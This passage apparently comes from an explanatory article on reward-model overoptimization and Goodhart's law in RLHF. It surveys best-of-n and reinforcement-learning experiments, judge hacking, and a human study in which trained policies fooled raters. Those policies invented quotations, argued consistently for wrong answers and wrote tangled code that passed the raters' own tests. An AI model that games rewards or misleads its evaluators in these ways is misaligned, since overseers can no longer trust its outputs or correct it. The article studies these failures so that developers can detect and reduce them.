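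Their results suggest that a good correlation is little protection against thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. But the harm can also appear late, as in one of their power-law examples, where the strong effect set in only when selection reached about 1 in 4 million. A developer who tested that measure with best-of-1,000 would see quality rising and might wrongly conclude that the noise was harmless.

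Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions of these results for selection above a cut-off, also assuming that the error is independent of true quality. If quality has no upper limit and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, expected quality rises without limit as the cut-off rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the usual one) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality eventually falls back to its average without selection. As long as the error is independent of quality, selection can be "harmful" only by losing what it gained, and on average it never does worse than picking an answer at random.

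*Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast best-of-n selection loses its gains. If the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t^ν, the remaining gain eventually shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/ν). The gain then halves with about 4 times as many draws when ν is 2, and about 16 times as many when ν is 4, so it shrinks faster when errors have heavier tails.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

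When scores are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may not protect the policy from the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in this case, for any average score there is a policy that reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. This result does not require independence.

Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy scores above 10,000 on 1 in every 1,000 answers and otherwise matches the starting policy. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats, because 999 in 1,000 answers are the same as before. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats. When true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original cannot be much better, however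 high its score.

Kwa and colleagues proved only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. They think training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the score and the divergence, which leaves room for quality to improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a set value. Best-of-n selection is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws, best-of-n scores can grow no faster than a power of log n, so the method cannot combine an enormous score with a tiny divergence.

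A person who rates answers from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most 9 points, but most reward models have no such limit. To check whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of word fragments, and used the medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The distributions looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

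They also used a method from jailbreaking research to search for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This result mildly supports the bounded-defect view, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even if heavy tails did appear, capping the score would remove this failure without anyone having to find each overrated answer. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce errors when very large rewards are real, as in a stock-trading system.

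### Errors that depend on quality

The independence assumption requires raters to be equally erratic about good and bad answers. If they are not, even normally distributed errors can do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows this for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, about 62% are correct. The share falls back to 50% above 2 and to 6% above 4. Raters who recognized correct answers fairly consistently but sometimes greatly overrated wrong ones could produce this pattern.

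Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Raters judge excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large random errors on middling ones. As selection gets stricter, nearly all the top scores go to middling answers with lucky ratings, and expected quality falls back to the average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the worst answers have the thickest tail of errors, and expected quality falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. Checking only the mean and variance of raters' errors would therefore not reveal the problem.

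Dependence is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter. Under *benign* Goodhart, the score becomes less informative among top scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum. Under *weak* Goodhart, the goal stays below its maximum, and under *strong* Goodhart, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any harmful selection.

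When quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi give the slope as (Var(X) + c)/(Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). If c is 0.25, raters tend to be too generous to good answers, and with the variances from the first example, a score of 3 implies a true quality of about 1.9. If c is −0.25, raters tend to be too harsh on good answers, and the same score implies 2.25. Higher scores still mean better answers in both cases, so the effect is benign.

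Their proof assumes that quality varies more than the error does. If the error instead had a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality, the slope would be −0.25, and higher-scored answers would tend to be worse. Raters would have to undervalue good answers so much that they ranked them below bad ones, as they might on a subject where the correct answer sounds implausible to most people.

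Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case shows strong Goodhart. Quality follows an exponential distribution, errors are heavy-tailed, and bad answers get the large errors. Strict selection then drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. A developer therefore needs to know both how heavy the error's tail is and which answers get the large errors before judging a measure safe.

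The same problem can arise when a proxy looks accurate overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever she has already seen. Their proxy represented her original tastes correctly but underestimated how easily they would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The simulation had no random rating errors, and a developer could in principle correct the proxy's one wrong assumption.

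Under the normal model of noise, true quality can only rise with the score, but Gao and colleagues found that it eventually fell. They concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or another Goodhart effect was involved. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they think it more likely that error and quality were not independent. By favoring answers with large errors, training may also have selected features that make answers worse.

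## Measure where higher scores stop meaning better answers

To find where true quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure it repeatedly as optimization pressure rises. Human judgements are too expensive for this, because the differences can be small and each measurement needs many labels. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a large reward model, which they called the *gold* reward model, as the measure of true quality.

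### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results. Since the gold score counts as true quality here, any disagreement between the two models is an error in the proxy.

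They optimized for the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, with n as high as 60,000 (about 10 nats of KL divergence). Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled answers from the policy and selected the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest. Out of 10 answers, that was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question are often this irregular, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

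### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which quality first improves, and β is how quickly further pressure erodes the improvement. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.5 when d = 1 and returns to zero when d = 2. By the usual formula for best-of-n, those distances correspond to only about 6 and 147 draws.

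The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same two numbers, the peak would be at d = 2.7 and the gain would last until d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. In practice the coefficients differ between the two methods, but a later peak is consistent with reinforcement learning using more KL divergence for the same effect. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says that its formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

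Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment to n = 60,000. They could not find an equally good formula for the proxy score. This is awkward for developers, who normally see only that score.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

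### What the coefficients may mean

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues treat the difference between its slope and α as a measure of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 as before. The ratio of α to the proxy's slope is then two thirds, as in the earlier example of rating noise.

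| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (approx.) | Proxy score | Gold score if noise were the only problem | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The gold score keeps rising in the fifth column, so simple noise alone cannot explain a falling curve. Independent heavy-tailed errors could make the gold score fall, but not below its starting level, so a drop below that level would rule out independent noise of any shape. Noisy labels cannot explain the fall in this experiment either, because the gold model labelled every pair consistently with its own scores.

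The curve alone is not enough to tell all four Goodhart effects apart. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart, because optimization directed at a feature that never improved quality is wasted from the start.

Suppose the answers in the training comparisons ran from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones were usually better. To tell extremal from causal Goodhart, a developer can lengthen some answers within that range and check whether they improve. In the extremal case, length itself helps within the range, so expanding a 150-word answer to 250 words improves it, and problems start only somewhere beyond 300 words. In the causal case, the longer answers were better only because their writers had more to report, so the same expansion adds padding and no quality.

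The two cases also need different corrections. Ratings of very long answers would teach the reward model where length stops helping. To correct the causal fault, the developer would need ratings that compare padded and concise versions of the same answer.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

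This is evidence that a larger policy doesn't automatically find a reward model's faults under less optimization pressure. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers thought neither policy was capable of adversarial strategies. The same gold model also scored both policies, so if a more capable policy had made mistakes too subtle for that model to detect, its scores would have treated those answers as better than they were.

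Adding or strengthening a KL penalty made no measurable difference to a policy's gold score at a given distance from its starting point, although penalized policies reached higher proxy scores. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a certain distance, and an unpenalized policy had the same gold score when it passed that distance. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

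Early stopping can prevent the damage from an exploit without removing the exploit. The reward model still scores the same answers too highly, so they may reappear if a developer trains for longer or relaxes the penalty.

### Why a rise can turn into a fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation that holds even if the reward model does not get worse on unfamiliar answers. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Any reward function rises at a constant rate in one direction across this solid. The directions for the true reward and the proxy usually differ by some angle.

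Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at least until the policy reaches a side of the solid. After that, the policy can only move along that side in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose that an answer's accuracy can range from 0 to 1 and its padding from 0 to 2. True quality is accuracy minus half the padding, but the proxy score is accuracy plus half the padding. If both start at zero, the path that raises the proxy score fastest adds half a unit of padding for each unit of accuracy. When accuracy reaches its maximum of 1, the proxy score is 1.25 and true quality is 0.75. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy score. When padding reaches its maximum of 2, the proxy score is 2 and true quality is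 back to 0.

The proxy overvalued padding by the same amount throughout. The harm appeared late because training had a better way to raise the score until that way ran out. A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that optimization has taken the policy beyond the reward model's training data, which makes Gao and colleagues' reading of β less certain. An exploit that appears late in training may also have been available earlier.

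Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies at various angles to them, and in 19.3% of experiments the true reward rose and then fell. Falls were less likely when the angle was small. The percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so we can infer little from it about how often language models overoptimize.

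They also derived a stopping rule for developers who can put an upper limit on the angle. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below the sine of that angle times the fastest possible rate of gain. In the padding example, the angle is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is 80% of the fastest rate. Once accuracy has reached its maximum, adding padding raises the proxy at 45% of that rate, so the rule stops training exactly where quality peaks.

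The rule prevented a fall in all their experiments, but average losses of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. These losses occur because the rule guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows. If readers wanted the material that looked like padding, stopping there would give up an improvement. The rule also no longer protects against a fall if the developer underestimates the angle.

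### Tests on newer models and training methods

Later work shows that an imperfect proxy can produce several different quality curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same number of points to every answer. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so best-of-n selection does no harm. Quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. The rare ten-point bonuses described earlier don't meet those conditions, and quality rises, falls and then begins to recover.

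Some recent training runs show no useful rise. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Another language model, the judge, provided the reward after seeing the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because the problems have known answers, Wang could measure true correctness without a gold reward model.

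Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. These are the results for the smaller policy with three of the judges:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Correct answers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
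| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The largest of these judges accepted an answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge was the cause of that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with direct rewards, and its flat accuracy may partly reflect the short training.

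*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result in legal reasoning. GRPO training raised the proxy score while accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. They resemble the lease answer with its irrelevant clause numbers, except that here the training also made the conclusions worse.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the clearest support for a rise followed by a fall. The researchers trained policies to write stories using online direct preference optimization, which draws two answers from the current policy, has a judge pick the better one, and makes that answer more likely. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. Some judges gave an immediate verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning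 first. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the gold model's rating of the policy rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501.

On a fixed set of stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal errors on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimization. The newer result is a reason not to rely on that finding, because a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may poorly predict its errors on the answers that training will produce.

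Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The weakest penalty they tried produced the highest gold ratings. This fits the view that the KL penalty acts as early stopping, if those runs had not yet reached their peak.

#### More comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the best achievable quality improves with more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, including when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well.

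Either form implies steeply diminishing returns. If the square-root form continued to hold, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Their theoretical model also suggests that the KL divergence a developer can usefully use grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data would support only about 2.3 more nats.

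This counts against a version of the bounded-defect view that relies on collecting more ratings of ordinary answers. It matters less for targeted correction, because Aouad and colleagues decided in advance which pairs to compare, whereas a developer can look for answers the reward model overvalues and collect ratings of those. They also used no human labels and only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy.

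#### More capable models

The recent evidence on policy size is mixed. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their peaks when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. The larger policies' earlier peaks seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, but they measured the peak by KL divergence, and a larger policy might move further in each step. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better and there was no such early decline.

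Wang found that the judge's ability mattered more clearly than the policy's size. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training ended up accepting fewer new wrong ones, and within a model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. He had too few pairings of judge and policy to rule out that the gap in ability between them decides the outcome instead.

Stronger models may also need exploits less because they can do more of the task. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluated coding agents on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger agents did better on the hidden ones, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, exploited their reward less often, and that a better reward reduced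 the rate further. The rate was still 11.9% with both improvements.

These results don't support a simple form of the adaptive-failure view in which greater capability always makes exploitation worse. They also don't show that the problem disappears. Known exploits could become less common while others remain that the hidden tests or gold measure can't detect.

### How to run such a measurement

A developer can repeat the basic experiment on a current model without a large budget for human labels.

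1. Choose a gold measure that is much more reliable than the proxy, and keep it out of the policy's training. For mathematics or code, it can be a check of the actual result.
2. Train several proxies that differ in size and in the amount of data.
3. Optimize against each proxy in stages, recording the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence at every stage.
4. Fit a curve to the early stages, predict the later ones, and then check the prediction.

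For best-of-n selection, one batch of answers is enough to estimate the expected gold score for every n smaller than the batch. For example, four answers ranked by proxy score form six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of these, the second wins two and the third wins one. The expected gold score under best-of-2 is therefore three sixths of the top answer's gold score, plus two sixths of the second's and one sixth of the third's. Beirami and colleagues provide a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence than the usual formula.

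The bounded-defect view would gain support if improving the reward model moved the peak beyond any optimization pressure the developer plans to use, and if the peak stayed there with a more capable policy and a different training method. If the peak kept returning to the planned range after each improvement, that would favour the adaptive-failure view. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which is encouraging for the bounded-defect view, but the quality of every optimized policy still depends on when its developer stops optimizing.

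The measurement can easily make a flawed proxy look safer than it is. This happens if the experiment ends before the gold score peaks. The average gold score can also keep rising while a minority of answers become much worse, so the developer should check the lowest scores as well as the mean. If the proxy and gold models come from the same family or were trained on similar data, they may share faults, which makes the gap between their scores look too small.

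In the story-writing experiment, 94% of the answers from one highly rated policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different judge to compare the best policies trained by the two kinds of judge, and it chose the kind with the higher gold ratings in only 42 of 80 cases. Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the pothole answer to the riddle higher than "A sponge", which most people would call correct.

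The main weakness would remain even if a gold model predicted human ratings perfectly. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A gold model that imitated the tenant's hurried rater would give the lease answer a 6, and the experiment would record that as its true quality. The proxy's 9 would then look 3 points too high, and the results would not show the rater's 4-point error.

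## Separate the reward model's mistakes from the human rater's

If the developer in the lease example collects a thousand fresh ratings of answers stuffed with clause numbers and retrains the reward model on them, the model's score for the lease answer should fall from 9 towards the rater's 6. It won't fall to the lawyer's 2, because raters with four minutes each will keep giving such answers a 6, and the retrained model will repeat their mistake more reliably as it imitates them more accurately.

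A developer can find a reward model's errors by asking people to rate the same outputs, since the model is supposed to predict people's ratings. Finding the raters' own errors requires a better judge, who may be expensive or may not exist. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the same bias. The bounded-defect view is therefore better supported for mistakes that only the reward model makes.

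### Where reward models depart from people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For 100 pairs of plain and exaggerated answers per feature, they compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, more than half the time for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time for list formatting.

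The preference for jargon and vagueness therefore came mostly from the reward models, but people largely shared the preference for lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. More ratings from the same people would preserve this preference. The experiment can't show whether the preference is a mistake, because it uses the human majority as its standard.

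Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. This cut the average rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% and halved the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test. Targeted training can therefore reduce reward-model error, but much of it remained. These figures also come from fixed pairs of answers, and a policy under training could still find other answers that the corrected models overrate.

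### The 2024 study with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on an imperfect reward also makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY consists of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. APPS consists of programming problems, with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

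Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers started from Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, taught each to imitate good examples, and then optimized it with PPO. They tried three training rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
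- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this rule imitated the way they worked.

The researchers then hired people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct judgements. The researchers had already dismissed applicants who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, so these raters were probably better than average.

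Training barely improved correctness on either task, but it raised approval on both.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
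| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judged to be right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without that restriction, the rate could rise just because training had removed the obvious errors and left those that were harder to spot.

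Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the result. The raters also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540.

#### What changed in the answers

The starting model often made up evidence for its answers too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it became more convincing after training. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer to be correct. The starting model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument.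 The trained model argued consistently for its wrong choice and made subtler errors of reasoning.

Its programs also became harder to check. They used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had trouble following them and relied on running tests. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

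#### The control and the failed detector

To check whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for persuading anyone, and raters often said they were unsure.

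The researchers then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar one on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. It scored 99.3% at separating flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing would score 50%. On the model trained by RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. Success at detecting planted deception is therefore weak evidence that developers can recognize exploits that arise in training, which is the second condition of the bounded-defect view, though the failure of a single method is also weak evidence that they can't.

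### Could the reward models have judged correctness?

The most serious objection to the study is that neither QuALITY reward model received the passage during the policy's training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this when they inspected the study's code and reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Each reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

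The policy was given only the opening of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. A policy that usually lacks the information to find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. The starting policy chose option B 88.5% of the time, and when the team repeated the training, the resulting policies chose the same letter in about 98% of answers.

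Chandna and colleagues call these problems major bugs and say that the original paper never mentions them. A table in the original paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily miss that the reward model received none.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, since a person in a hurry cannot check a long article against every argument either. Some earlier experiments had also withheld the text from judges. They said that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said they had never told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

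Withholding the passage from the reward model is partly defensible as a way to model human weakness. Before training, raters who had the passage accepted 41–47% of wrong answers, so three minutes with it did not help them much. But a hurried rater can at least look up a suspicious quotation, and the reward model could not. The policy's shortened passage is harder to defend this way, because it has nothing to do with what raters can see. Still, the shortening may not have prevented all learning. Rewarding correctness in the control did make the policy more accurate, so if that run used the same shortened passages, the imperfect reward is still partly responsible.

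#### What the rerun found

Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model but made several changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%.

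They then went back to using missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must have helped remove the original pattern. This conflicts with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for it.

The rerun also included no human raters, so it could not show whether a policy whose accuracy stayed flat while its reward rose was learning to persuade people. Even the improved policy answered 28% of the questions wrong. Suppose its wrong answers had become as convincing as those in the original study, with raters accepting 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%. Raters would still accept fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, about 20 instead of about 24, because the policy would give fewer wrong answers.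 A developer could therefore have a more useful model whose remaining errors were harder to catch.

The objection applies less strongly to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that the policy received shortened descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain this policy, and they doubt that these limits explain most of the effect. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. Fresh labels could hardly have made the reward match the raters much better. Its main fault, which the raters shared, was relying on a few simple tests that miss many errors.

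The QuALITY result gives some support to the bounded-defect view, because outsiders found specific faults in the training setup, and correcting them, along with other changes, made the policy much more accurate. The programming result is better evidence for exploits that work on people. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute how much we can learn from the 2024 study about ordinary training on paid raters' judgements.

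### Ratings before and after the outcome

A later human study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), changed what raters knew when they gave their ratings. It trained shopping assistants based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. One version was trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other on feedback given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the 8K resolution she needed. A language model gave the training feedback for both.

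The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
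| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. By that measure, customers of the first assistant would have been better off on average buying nothing, but they rated it about as highly as the second assistant's customers rated theirs. A reward model that predicted these immediate ratings perfectly would have given the two assistants about the same average score, even though the second was better.

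The remedy worked without anyone having to list the misleading claims an assistant might make. Once evaluators knew the outcome, a false claim about resolution no longer got a good rating, and neither would a new false claim about another feature the customer cared about. This supports the bounded-defect view's third condition, that a fix removes the cause. The effect also appeared outside shopping, on a set of tests for made-up information, where the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on feedback with outcomes.

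However, a single fact determined whether each purchase was a mistake, and the participants learned it within minutes, whereas someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out for thirty years. The human study also compared two trained assistants but left out the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much worse training on immediate feedback made people's decisions.

Feedback from a language model can contain errors that people would not make. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on a shopping task. Such results show that a policy can exploit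 an evaluator, but we need human ratings to know whether it would fool people too.

### How to locate the gap

A developer can find out whose mistakes a policy is exploiting by having the reward model, time-limited raters and untimed experts judge the same answers from before and after training.

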